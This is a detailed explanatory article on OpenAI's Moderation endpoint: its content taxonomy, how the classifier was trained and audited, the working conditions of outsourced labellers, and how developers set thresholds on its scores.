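Sexual content, hate and violence have numbered levels. Level 0 is for text that touches on the subject but is acceptable, and higher numbers are more severe.

| Category | Undesired | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | S3: involves minors<br>S2: depicts certain acts that could be illegal in real life<br>S1: other erotic content | S0: non-erotic or contextualised content, such as medical or sex education material |
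| Hate | H2: threatens a group or calls for violence against it<br>H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral references to group identity<br>H0.b: hate speech in context, such as a quotation for commentary |
| Violence | V2: extremely graphic violence<br>V1: threats, or support for violence | V0: neutral depictions of violence in context |
| Self-harm | SH: graphic descriptions of self-harm, or support for it | None listed |
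| Harassment | HR: text that could torment or annoy individuals in real life, or make harassment more likely | None listed |

The exempt levels are for text that contains alarming words for an acceptable reason. A leaflet on contraception is S0, and a newspaper's critical quotation from a racist speech is H0.b. In a similar pair that Markov and colleagues give from a public dataset, "D3ath to all immigrants" is labeled hateful, but "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail" is not.

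The old content filter could label a neutral mention of race or religion "sensitive," but such a mention is acceptable under H0.a. Swearing, which the old filter was supposed to label unsafe, has no category, so a developer who wanted to block it needed another tool.

### Why levels help labellers agree

The levels exist partly because undesired texts differ in severity. A call to kill everyone in a group can have different consequences from a claim that its members are dishonest. Markov and colleagues also write that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement among labellers, but they give no figures.

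For example, one labeller might put a sex scene at S2 and another might put it at S1. They disagree about the level, but both levels are undesired, so they still agree that the scene is sexual. Exempt levels also help. A labeller who could choose only "sexual" or "not sexual" might hesitate over a leaflet on sexually transmitted infections, which is plainly about sex. With the exempt level S0, the labeller can record that the leaflet is about sex without marking it as undesired.

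Even with these levels, two people can disagree about whether a joke about a nationality is a neutral reference (H0.a) or a derogatory stereotype (H1), and their choice determines whether the text counts as hateful.

### Eight predictions

The classifier predicts whether a text belongs to each of the five categories and whether it belongs to each of the most severe levels, S3, H2 and V2. It doesn't separately predict S2, S1, H1 or V1, which count only towards their category. A developer therefore can't use it to allow ordinary erotica while blocking depictions of illegal acts between adults.

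One text can have several labels. A threat to kill the members of a religion is hateful, threatening and violent. But the predicted labels don't always follow the definitions. Apidog's *Moderations*, an unofficial copy of OpenAI's API reference, includes a sample response that flags "I want to kill them" as violence and threatening hate but not as hate, although threatening hate is by definition a kind of hate. A developer who checked only the general hate flag would have missed this sentence.

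The sentence is also an odd example of hate, since "them" could be anybody. After OpenAI added a harassment category, its sample response flagged the same sentence for harassment but not for either kind of hate.

### The endpoint's categories, then and now

OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022) matches the paper's category codes to the names developers see. At launch, the endpoint returned seven of the eight predictions because OpenAI held back harassment for further improvement. OpenAI has since added harassment and five more categories, and the endpoint now accepts images for some categories.

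| Endpoint category | 2022 code | Available | Accepts images |
|---|---|---|---|
| sexual | S | August 2022 | Yes |
| sexual/minors | S3 | August 2022 | No |
| hate | H | August 2022 | No |
| hate/threatening | H2 | August 2022 | No |
| violence | V | August 2022 | Yes |
| violence/graphic | V2 | August 2022 | Yes |
| self-harm | SH | August 2022 | Yes |
| self-harm/intent | None | By October 2023 | Yes |
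| self-harm/instructions | None | By October 2023 | Yes |
| harassment | HR | By October 2023 | No |
| harassment/threatening | None | By October 2023 | No |
| illicit | None | September 2024 | No |
| illicit/violent | None | September 2024 | No |

OpenAI had added the two harassment categories and the two new self-harm categories by 21 October 2023, and may have done so months earlier. A sample response that luizmarcus (2023) posted that day on the code-sharing site GitHub includes all four.

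The new self-harm categories separate texts that may need different responses. A message in which someone says they plan to cut themselves tonight falls under intent, and an explanation of how to do it falls under instructions. An application could show the first writer a helpline and block the second writer's text. At launch, both texts fell under the single self-harm category.

The illicit category covers advice or instructions on committing illicit acts, and illicit/violent covers such text when it also refers to violence or getting a weapon. OpenAI's current guide gives "how to shoplift" as an example of illicit text. That phrase contains no advice, so the category apparently also covers requests for instructions.

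When OpenAI introduced image support in September 2024, it said it was working to extend that support to more categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still lists the same categories for images. If a developer sends an image without text, the endpoint returns a score of 0 for every text-only category. A hateful picture therefore gets a 0 for hate without being assessed for it, and a careless developer could mistake that score for a clean result. OpenAI has a separate classifier for sexual images of children, which only approved organisations can use, and it tells developers not to send suspected material to the ordinary model.

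OpenAI also changed the wording of some older categories. According to dao-ai's *适度* ("Moderation"), an unofficial copy of the early guide, violence originally meant content that "promotes or glorifies violence" or celebrates suffering. The current definition covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. A restrained account of a battle would not have met the original definition, and would probably have been exempt as V0, but it meets the current one.

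In the early guide, a flag meant that the text violated OpenAI's usage policies. In the current guide, it means that the content is potentially harmful, and developers are supposed to apply their own policies. This makes the broader definition of violence easier to defend, since a site about military history can ignore violence flags.

### Four bans without a category

The five top-level categories correspond to five of the nine kinds of content that OpenAI had banned in November 2021. The other four (political content, spam, deception and malware) had no category, and none of the classifiers that OpenAI named in March 2022 covered them either.

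OpenAI does not appear to have explained the omission. Plausibly, these four depend more on purpose and scale than on wording, so labellers who saw only the text would have to guess. A paragraph praising a senator, for example, might come from a campaign or a school essay.

Harassment gives this explanation some support. Its 2022 definition depends on what people might do with a text, and it was the only category that OpenAI did not release. The classifier was also fairly inaccurate on harassment, but on the public test set it scored about the same on graphic violence, which OpenAI released.

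Malware fits less well, because a specialist can often tell what a program does by reading it, although a tool that encrypts files may be either a backup utility or part of an extortion scheme. The obstacle may instead have been that labellers would have needed to read code to recognise malware.

Another possible reason is that Markov and colleagues wanted their taxonomy to be useful across research and industry. Most website operators want to keep out threats and sexual content involving minors, but many welcome political argument. OpenAI's ban on campaigning applied to its own customers, and other organisations might have had little use for a classifier that enforced it.

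The illicit category later covered part of the gap. It seems to include requests for instructions on writing ransomware or running a fraud, but it doesn't clearly include a finished phishing email, which deceives its reader without advising anyone how to commit a crime.

### Fiction, insults and reclaimed slurs

Markov and colleagues give "I will kill you" as a hard case in their paper. They would label it as violence, but they accept that it may be unobjectionable in fiction. The classifier cannot detect that a line comes from a novel unless the surrounding text makes it clear. A developer who checks a story sentence by sentence may therefore get more flags than one who sends the whole scene, where the line might be exempt as violence in context. Even then, the exemption applies only to neutral depictions, and good thrillers seldom depict murder neutrally.

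Insults are hard to classify when they target an unprotected group. OpenAI's definition of hate lists race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste, so an insult to chess players is not hate. It didn't clearly fit the paper's definition of harassment either, because that definition was about individuals. The current guide covers such insults by defining harassment as harassing language towards any target, and gives hateful content about chess players as an example.

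The list leaves it unclear how to classify content about some other groups. It doesn't include age, so contempt for old people should count as harassment rather than hate. It doesn't include immigrants either, but calls for their deaths were labelled as hate in the public training data. A labeller could justify that by citing nationality or ethnicity, although "immigrant" is strictly neither.

Markov and colleagues do not discuss reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use among themselves with affection or pride. The paper defines hateful content as abusive and targeting people because of their group identity, so a gay man's friendly use of a slur should be acceptable. But his use doesn't quite fit either exempt level, because he isn't making a neutral reference or quoting someone to comment on them. The same words from a stranger could be abuse, and a short message often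 doesn't show who is speaking. The labeller has to guess, and will probably guess wrong if they have never heard the friendly use.

### American data and outvoted labellers

Markov and colleagues acknowledge that much of their data came from a US-centred context and that they designed the taxonomy to fit it. They based S2, the level for potentially illegal sexual acts, mostly on American law.

The reliance on American law probably mattered little in practice. A labeller in a country with different laws might move a text between S1 and S2, but both levels produce the same "sexual" label. The data is a bigger concern, because a classifier trained mostly on American examples may not recognise an insult that is familiar only in Nigeria or India. The law matters more for the illicit category, since growing cannabis at home is legal in some places and a crime in others, and OpenAI's definition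 does not specify a jurisdiction.

The paper's other main caveat is that labellers disagree. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. Agreement was only 14%, and disagreements most often arose because Waseem had identified hate speech where other labellers saw none.

The usual remedy is a majority vote, but this can outvote a minority almost every time. If only 10% of labellers recognise a certain phrase as an insult, and three randomly chosen labellers vote on a text containing it, the chance that at least two recognise the insult is 2.8%. With five labellers, the chance of a majority falls to about 0.9%. Adding more labellers to each vote makes the problem worse if the mix stays the same.

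Markov and colleagues warn that such votes can mute the opinions of marginalised people, and that this is especially unjust when the decisions are about them. They do not explain how OpenAI combined the answers when its labellers disagreed.

One alternative is to keep each labeller's answer. Markov and colleagues cite Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), who trained models this way and got results as good as or better than those from combined labels. The models could also estimate how much people would disagree about a text. In the example above, the classifier could learn that about one person in ten objects to the phrase, whereas a majority vote would usually teach it that the phrase is harmless.

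This approach works best when each person labels many texts, which is demanding when the texts describe abuse and suicide. Someone also still has to decide whether to flag a text when one person in ten objects to it. Ovesdotter Alm (2011), whom Markov and colleagues also cite, argues that subjective tasks neither have nor need a single correct answer.

OpenAI mainly tried to reduce disagreement among labellers by making its instructions more precise. This makes labels more consistent, which helps because inconsistent labels confuse a classifier. But it also moves the decision about what counts as undesired from the labellers to whoever writes the instructions. A more diverse group of labellers would change little if they all had to apply a definition of hate that they had no part in writing.

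## How was the Moderation classifier built?

OpenAI built the Moderation classifier by fine-tuning a small GPT model on labelled text. The text came from public datasets, language models and OpenAI's customers, and outsourced workers labelled much of it. The main difficulty was finding enough undesired text to train on. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%.

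### Starting with almost no examples

OpenAI needed some labelled text before it could train a rough first version of the classifier or teach labellers the job. Some of this text came from public datasets, including about half of the training data from a toxic comment competition run by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective.

Public data was a poor match for the text the classifier would be used on. Other researchers had labelled it by their own definitions, and it consisted mostly of short texts from sites like Twitter and Wikipedia. Texts from OpenAI's customers were usually much longer and often contained few-shot prompts, which give the model several worked examples before the real task. There was also very little public data on self-harm or extremely graphic violence.

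OpenAI filled these gaps by having GPT-3 write examples. Markov and colleagues reproduce a prompt that asks for a forum post about cutting, with some spelling or grammar errors. The narrator must be a friend and a young teenage girl, and the act must have happened last week. The post must include the word "camera" but not the phrase "self-harm". OpenAI randomized such details to make the texts more varied. Excluding "self-harm" presumably also stopped the classifier from relying on that phrase.

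### Choosing which texts people should read

Once it had a rough classifier, OpenAI used it to decide what people should label next, a technique called active learning. Each round had three stages:

1. OpenAI took a large random sample of its customers' texts, masked personal information, and scored the texts with the latest classifier.
2. Three samplers, running in parallel, selected texts for labelling. One chose at random, one chose among texts that scored above a threshold in some category, and one chose texts with scores closest to 0.5.
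3. OpenAI combined the selections and adjusted the mix to make it more diverse.

The high-score sampler finds texts that are likely undesired, as well as the classifier's confident mistakes, such as a harmless text with a score of 0.95. Another sampler picks texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least sure and a human label is especially informative. The random sampler finds few undesired texts, but it keeps part of the training data representative of real traffic. It is also the only one of the three that can find undesired texts the classifier has scored close to zero.

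The adjustment in the third stage used the square root of the number of texts in each group. Suppose OpenAI grouped texts by application (Markov and colleagues don't say what information it used to group them), and one application supplied 900 texts and another 100. Sampling in proportion to those numbers would give the larger application 90% of the sample, while sampling in proportion to their square roots, 30 and 10, would give it 75%.

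OpenAI says it had consent from every customer whose data it used to train its moderation models, and that customers could opt out.

Markov and colleagues compared active learning with purely random selection. They first trained a classifier on 6,000 labelled public examples. They then used it to score 500,000 customer texts, selected about 2,000 of those for labelling, and added them to the training data. They did this three times with each method. The table gives the share of selected texts that received each label.

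| Label | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hate, threatening | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Violence, extremely graphic | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
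| No undesired label | 96.57% | 59.54% | – |

About 40% of the texts that active learning selected were undesired, compared with 3.4% of the randomly selected ones. People therefore found about 12 times as many undesired texts for the same number read.

The ratio of 22.3 for threatening hate is imprecise. Over three rounds, it corresponds to roughly 40 texts against two in the random sample, so one more find in that sample would have lowered the ratio considerably. The saving was still clearly large, because at the random rate OpenAI would have had to label more than 130,000 texts to find 40 threats.

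The classifier trained with active learning improved more in every category, by up to ten times in AUPRC for rare ones. A tenfold gain is possible only when starting from a very low score. Markov and colleagues ran each strategy only once, so some of the difference could be luck, though luck is unlikely to explain an advantage in all eight categories.

### Checking the labels

OpenAI held regular calibration sessions to discuss borderline texts and cases where its own auditors disagreed with the outside labellers. It then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions.

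OpenAI also needed to measure how well the labellers were doing. Plain agreement between labellers and auditors was a poor measure, because nearly every text is harmless. If 0.17% of texts are hateful and an auditor checks 100 at random, there is an 84% chance that none is hateful. A labeller who can't recognise hate would then get a perfect score for that category.

OpenAI instead checked 20 texts per category. Ten were texts that the labeller had marked as undesired, which could reveal false positives. The other ten were texts to which the classifier gave a probability above 50%, which could reveal undesired texts the labeller had missed. OpenAI treated the auditor's labels as correct and calculated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

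F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented example for hate, the auditor agrees with eight of the labeller's ten hateful labels. Among the ten texts that the classifier picked, the auditor finds six hateful. The labeller had marked three of those six as hateful, and none of the other four. In total, the labeller marked 13 texts as hateful, 11 of them correctly, and the auditor found 14 hateful texts. Precision is 11/13, or 85%, recall is 11/14, or 79%, and F1 is about 81%. Because OpenAI calculated a separate score for each category, it could retrain a labeller who was good at recognising violence but poor at recognising hate.

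With only 20 texts, one changed label can move the score by several points. The audit also can't detect hateful texts that both the labeller and the classifier missed, because they would be in neither group of ten, so the recall in the example is probably too high.

OpenAI also searched for wrong labels in the training data. It periodically split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. When a model's prediction differed from the human label, OpenAI marked the text as suspect. Auditors then checked a random sample of the suspect texts, and if more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, people relabelled all the suspect texts.

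This method is good at finding slips, such as a tired labeller clicking the wrong button, but much worse at finding mistakes that labellers make consistently. If nearly all of them wrongly think an insult is harmless, both halves of the data will contain that mistake, and both models will learn it.

### Black blankets and other synthetic data

Even after several rounds of active learning, some subcategories had very few examples of undesired content. OpenAI put the existing examples into prompts, had a language model write similar texts, and sent these to labellers. Staff also inspected the generated texts by hand to avoid amplifying biases in the original examples. Markov and colleagues report that this produced a "nontrivial" improvement but don't give its size.

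OpenAI made another kind of synthetic data to reduce false positives. Earlier versions of the classifier had confidently labelled "black women." as hateful. OpenAI wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the subject with either a demographic group or a random object. It treated the sentence as hateful when the subject was "Latino" and as safe when the subject was "black blanket".

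The aim was to teach the classifier that neither a negative word nor a group's name is enough to make a text hateful, and that the combination matters. But every sentence from this template contains an insult. The classifier can learn from these sentences that insulting a blanket is harmless, and that the word "black" alone doesn't make an insult hateful. It would have to learn from other training data that a neutral mention of black women is harmless.

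Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones raised the AUPRC for hate on customers' texts from 0.417 to 0.551. Markov and colleagues attribute the gain to the contrast between groups and objects. That is plausible, but they didn't compare it with adding 69,000 examples of some other kind, so part of the gain may come from having more data. The same addition lowered the AUPRC for extremely graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. The templates reduced the bias against certain groups but didn't eliminate it.

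OpenAI also tried training on synthetic texts that nobody had checked. It generated twice as many examples as it had in its labelled training set, and labelled a text as undesired if the prompt had asked for undesired text. This made the classifier worse. A language model asked for something hateful may write something merely rude, which would make the automatic label wrong.

Earlier studies had found that such data helped, but many of them started with only a few labelled examples. OpenAI already had a large, carefully labelled dataset, so wrong labels could do more harm.

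### A small GPT model with eight heads

The classifier began as a pretrained GPT model. OpenAI replaced its final layer, which predicted the next token, with eight small networks called heads, one for each category. Each head passes the model's internal representation of the text through a layer of 256 units and produces one number. Markov and colleagues call the model "lightweight" but don't give its size. A small model makes sense for a free service that may have to check every input and output.

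Separate heads needed fewer parameters than a single deeper network with eight outputs, and they reduced interference, where learning one category makes the model worse at another. But nothing in this design forces the heads' outputs to be consistent, which probably explains how OpenAI's sample response could flag "I want to kill them" as threatening hate but not as hate.

OpenAI fine-tuned the model for up to three passes through the training data. During training, it randomly switched off 10% of the units in the heads, a common way to reduce memorisation of examples.

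OpenAI seems to have collected training data for the later GPT-4o-based model in a similar way. The company describes a repeated process that combined real-world text, active learning, expert labelling and targeted synthetic data.

### Making public data useful

A classifier can learn patterns from public data that don't hold elsewhere. If most of its hateful examples are tweets, for instance, it may learn to associate hashtags with hate. This would work well on other tweets but badly on blog posts.

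OpenAI tried to prevent this with Wasserstein Distance Guided Domain Adversarial Training. A domain is a source of text, such as public datasets or customers' traffic. The method splits the classifier into a feature extractor, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a classification head, which predicts the labels from those numbers. It also adds a third network, the critic.

The critic gives each text a number. Training adjusts the critic to make the average for public texts as far as possible from the average for customers' texts, while adjusting the feature extractor to make this gap as small as possible. If hashtags show that a text is public, training pushes the extractor to ignore them, but the extractor still has to keep whatever the classification head needs to recognise hate.

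In symbols, the gap is:

L_d = | E_s[f_d(f_z(x))] − E_t[f_d(f_z(x))] |

Here x is a text, f_z is the feature extractor and f_d is the critic. E_s is the average over the source domain (public texts), and E_t is the average over the target domain (customers' texts). The whole system then solves:

min over θ_z and θ_c of { L_c + λ × max over θ_d of L_d }

L_c is the ordinary classification loss, which is large when the predicted labels are wrong. The parameters of the extractor, the classification head and the critic are θ_z, θ_c and θ_d. The constant λ is the weight of the gap relative to the classification loss, and OpenAI set it to 0.01.

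The largest gap the critic can produce approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The approximation requires a limit on how sharply the critic's output can change. OpenAI therefore kept the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01, which also stops the critic from widening the gap simply by scaling up its output.

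The advantage of this method is that it can use customers' texts without labels, because the critic is trained only to predict where each text came from. Markov and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled customer texts. They compared ordinary and adversarial training on three datasets. The first contained the 90,000 public examples, the second added the 69,000 synthetic ones, and the third also added 60,000 labelled customer texts. The table gives the AUPRC on a separate set of customer texts, averaged over three runs, with ordinary training first and adversarial training second.

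| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With labelled customer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | .698 → .730 | .726 → .745 | .943 → .939 |
| Sexual, involving minors | .592 → .759 | .779 → .777 | .911 → .936 |
| Hate | .417 → .491 | .551 → .476 | .843 → .818 |
| Hate, threatening | .393 → .643 | .570 → .577 | .851 → .854 |
| Violence | .490 → .529 | .532 → .531 | .640 → .633 |
| Violence, extremely graphic | .165 → .453 | .093 → .507 | .443 → .533 |
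| Self-harm | .063 → .281 | .086 → .296 | .621 → .632 |
| Harassment | .258 → .369 | .326 → .356 | .453 → .482 |

When the classifier was trained only on public data, adversarial training helped in all eight categories. The AUPRC for self-harm rose from 0.063 to 0.281, which is still poor.

With the synthetic data included, adversarial training reduced the AUPRC for hate from 0.551 to 0.476, slightly below the 0.491 achieved without any synthetic data. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model failed to find a representation that worked well for both kinds of text. The synthetic template sentences also look nothing like customers' prompts. Training may have removed features useful for recognising hate along with those that identified the templates.

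Labelled customer texts helped more than adversarial training in most categories. With ordinary training, they raised the AUPRC from 0.551 to 0.843 for hate and from 0.086 to 0.621 for self-harm. Extremely graphic violence was an exception, where adversarial training without labelled customer texts scored 0.507 and ordinary training with 60,000 of them scored 0.443.

The figures for rare categories may be unreliable. The test set contained about 5,500 customer texts, and Markov and colleagues don't say how they chose them. If they chose them at random, the set would have contained only about five self-harm texts and two hateful threats, so ranking one or two texts differently could change the AUPRC a lot.

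It is also unclear whether OpenAI used adversarial training for the classifier it released. The paper recommends the method most strongly for the early stages of a project, when labelled customer texts are scarce.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

OpenAI checked which words the classifier was relying on. In one public dataset, 21 training examples contained the phrase "all immigrants", and 17 of them were hateful. A classifier trained on this data could learn that the phrase itself was hateful, and OpenAI's models did sometimes label "all immigrants." as hate.

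To find such cases, OpenAI took training examples and removed tokens one at a time until the classifier's score fell below 0.8. The tokens left near the end were the ones that kept the score high. This shortened the texts from an average of 722 characters to 16, or about three words. Markov and colleagues used other companies' classifiers and keyword lists to estimate that about 97% of the remaining key tokens really were unsafe.

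They reviewed the other 3% by hand and found several problems. Full stops and other irrelevant symbols sometimes raised the score. Some remaining texts were nearly as long as the originals, which suggested the model had memorised them. The classifier also handled disguised spelling badly. When someone put spaces between the letters of a sexual insult, the key tokens were only its last two letters.

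The 97% figure shows that the classifier usually reacts to plausibly harmful words, but not that it takes into account how a text uses them. A classifier that flagged every slur, including those in critical quotations, could do well on this test.

OpenAI's staff also tried to make each new version fail before its release, a practice known as red-teaming. They found that the "#" symbol raised the score for hate, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets from academic datasets, and that words like "black" raised the scores for hate and violence, so "I hate black cats!" could be mistaken for hate. OpenAI responded with more synthetic examples and a different mix of academic data. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that relying on staff to do this for every version doesn't scale well.

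### The people who read the texts

Markov and colleagues write that OpenAI found its labellers through outside companies, which selected people for their skill and their willingness to do difficult work. Counsellors vetted the candidates and explained the risks before the candidates agreed to take part. According to the paper, the labellers had access to mental health support and could stop at any time. Markov and colleagues thank the "data workers" but don't name their employers, say where they lived, or give their pay.

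Perrigo (2023) described the data labelling in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an article in TIME magazine. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, to label text about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen workers did the labelling, split into one team per subject. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work, six to nine times what the workers took home.

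The four workers Perrigo interviewed all said the work had left them mentally scarred. One described recurring visions after reading a graphic account of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. Sama disputed several of TIME's findings.

| | TIME's findings | Sama's response |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
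| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and some workers could get only group sessions | Individual and group sessions available at any time |

Other accounts don't settle how heavy the workload was. Okinyi, a former Sama worker, recalled reading up to 700 passages a day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Some of the disagreement may come from the passages getting longer, since nobody could carefully read 700 long passages in a day. In The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), workers say the passages were at first no more than two sentences long but later grew to five or six paragraphs.

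OpenAI told TIME that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. OpenAI's "previous understanding" was that Sama offered individual counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit material, and let them opt out without penalty. OpenAI later asked Sama for more information about working conditions, according to a spokesperson quoted by TheWrap, and Sama replied that it was leaving content moderation.

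That understanding is close to the paper's statement about welfare. If the statement was meant to include Sama, it may have described what Sama promised more than what its workers experienced. But the paper appeared in August 2022, months after Sama stopped working for OpenAI, so the statement may be about other companies.

Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked for illegal images in a separate project. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. Workers told Perrigo that managers had cited a different reason, TIME's recent investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work, though harmful, had been a way to provide for their families.

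Sama's labels probably helped to train the Moderation classifier, but neither OpenAI nor Sama appears to have confirmed this. OpenAI did confirm that Sama's workers contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content that OpenAI eventually built into ChatGPT, and ChatGPT used the Moderation endpoint at launch. The dates also fit, as Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022 and the endpoint came out that August. Sama's three teams covered the same subjects as the three categories with severity levels.

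The Wall Street Journal, citing an unnamed OpenAI research paper, reports that people wrote some of the texts the workers reviewed and AI systems generated others. The paper is probably the one by Markov and colleagues, which describes matching sources.

It is unclear whether Sama's labels went into the Moderation classifier. OpenAI was building several classifiers at the time, and it said the Sama work also helped to remove toxic text from its models' training data. It had used other labellers too, including the Taskup contractor behind the AI Dungeon leak. Even if Sama's labels were used, there is no public information about what share of the classifier's training data they made up.

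## What does the endpoint return, and what can a developer do with it?

The Moderation endpoint returns a score for each category of undesired content, a true-or-false flag for each category, and one overall flag. The developer decides what to do with flagged text, since the endpoint doesn't block anything. Developers can also ignore OpenAI's flags and apply their own thresholds to the scores.

### One request and its response

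A request needs an API key, the name of a moderation model and the text to check. In OpenAI's sample command, the text is "I want to kill them." The developer no longer needs the template and settings that the old content filter required.

The response is in JSON, a format for structured data that programs can easily read. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the current guide for developers, includes a full response to an image, a single frame from a war film. A response to a text has the same fields. These are the results for six of the 13 categories:

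| Category | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| violence | 0.860 | true |
| violence/graphic | 0.377 | false |
| harassment/threatening | 0.0022 | false |
| harassment | 0.0012 | false |
| self-harm | 0.0011 | false |
| sexual | 0.0000002 | false |

The overall flag is true because one flagged category is enough to set it. An application that read only this flag couldn't distinguish a violent frame from a sexual one.

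Each category gets a score from 0 to 1, and its flag becomes true when the score is high enough. Neither the response nor the guide gives the cut-off scores. A participant in the forum thread *Can the moderation API be used or non OpenAI related content?* suggests finding them by experiment, which means sending many texts and noting the scores at which flags appear.

Another field shows whether each score applies to text, an image or both. For the war film, the harassment entry is empty because that category covers only text. According to the guide, text-only categories score 0 when the input is only an image, yet harassment scores 0.0012 in this example. The empty entry therefore shows more reliably than the score that the endpoint did not check the image for harassment.

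### The application decides

The endpoint blocks prohibited content only if the developer writes code to do so, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use* (2022) reported on launch day that it would "weed out and block" such content. OpenAI's guide suggests filtering the content, sending it to a person for review, or taking action against accounts that keep submitting flagged material. An application can also request another completion from the language model, or just log the result.

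How an application should respond to flagged text depends on who wrote it. If a model wrote it, the application can discard it and try again, and the user may never notice. A false positive on a user's message is more annoying because the application can't regenerate it. Some applications should let certain flagged messages through. A participant in the same thread gives the example of a forum for suicide survivors, where people need to be able to talk about cutting.

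Developers can also be stricter than OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI's cut-off for violence is 0.50 (all the figures in this example are invented). A website for crime writers relies on OpenAI's flag, while a homework helper for children blocks anything that scores 0.20 or more. Both use a language model to write paragraphs, and three of them get these scores:

| Violence score | OpenAI's flag | Crime writers' site | Homework helper |
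|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | false | Shows the paragraph | Shows the paragraph |
| 0.47 | false | Shows the paragraph | Blocks it and tries again |
| 0.81 | true | Sends it to a person | Blocks it and tries again |

The second paragraph might describe a medieval execution. Its score falls just under OpenAI's cut-off, so the crime writers' site shows it but the children's homework helper blocks it. The homework helper will also block more harmless history than the crime writers' site. Each category has its own score, so the homework helper's developer could limit this by setting a low threshold for violence and a higher one for another category.

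### What calibration changed

The model that OpenAI released in September 2024 has calibrated scores, so a score should match the probability that the content belongs in the category. Of 1,000 texts that score about 0.20 for violence, about 200 should meet OpenAI's definition of violence. Without calibration, a higher score still suggests that a text is more likely to be violent, but a score of 0.20 could correspond to a probability of 2% or 60%. A developer would have to label many examples to find the actual probability.

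With calibrated scores, a developer can work out a threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a text is violent, M the cost of showing a violent text, and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better on average when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If the homework helper's developer thinks showing a child a violent text is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.50.

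This works only if the scores are also calibrated for the application's own traffic, which may contain much less violence than the texts OpenAI used. Suppose 5% of OpenAI's texts were violent, but only 0.5% of the homework helper's are. If violent and harmless texts each look the same in both places, a score of 0.20 would mean a probability of about 2% in the homework helper. A threshold of 0.20 would then be much too strict. OpenAI's announcement does not describe the texts it used for calibration or give any measure of how closely the scores match real probabilities.

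### Why a threshold can fail on the next version

OpenAI warns in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies based on scores "may need recalibration over time". A new model can be better at separating violent texts from harmless ones and still give both lower scores. If the score for the execution paragraph fell from 0.47 to 0.15, the homework helper would start showing it to children without any error message, even though nobody had changed the application. An application that uses OpenAI's flags is less exposed, since OpenAI can adjust its cut-offs when it changes the model.

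Developers can delay a change by choosing a fixed version, or snapshot, which OpenAI says keeps a model's behaviour consistent. The name omni-moderation-latest refers to the newest version, while omni-moderation-2024-09-26 always refers to the same one. But OpenAI has deprecated text-moderation-007, the text-only predecessor of the 2024 model, so developers can't rely on a snapshot indefinitely. A careful developer would keep a set of labelled texts, run them through each new version, and choose a threshold that catches about the same share of the undesired ones.

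The move to the 2024 model probably required this, because calibration changed what the scores meant. OpenAI promised that scores would be "significantly more consistent" across future models, but developers have had little chance to test this because OpenAI's June 2026 information sheet still describes the September 2024 version.

### The insult that got through

Moving from the old content filter to the endpoint could change which texts were flagged, as well as the scores developers received. In *Moderation Endpoint vs Content Filter alpha*, a developer called vaibhav.garg reported that the endpoint did not flag "why don't you go and f\*\*\* yourself?" and gave it low scores in every category. The old filter had labelled it 2, or unsafe. He also had texts that scored fairly high in several categories but just missed the cut-off in each.

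Another developer, ruby_coder, replied that moderation was not "a nanny for adults" and that such language was normal in films and on television. He considered the change an improvement. Vaibhav.garg answered that that depended on the application, and that a replacement should be able to do at least what the old tool did. Ruby_coder's policy would probably suit the crime writers' site, and vaibhav.garg's would suit the homework helper.

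The old filter's label 2 covered swearing, hate and sexual content together, so its probability worked roughly like a single scale of offensiveness. A developer who wanted a stricter filter could act on a lower probability than OpenAI's recommended 70%. The endpoint has a separate scale for each category, and none of them measures swearing. Lowering the thresholds far enough to catch the insult would also block a lot of harmless text. But separate scales let a chat application for adults allow swearing and still block racial hatred.

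Vaibhav.garg had tried adding up all the scores. This can catch a text that narrowly misses several cut-offs, but it doesn't help when every score is low. The total is also hard to interpret because the categories overlap. For the war film it is about 1.24, mostly because the same scene counts towards both violence and graphic violence.

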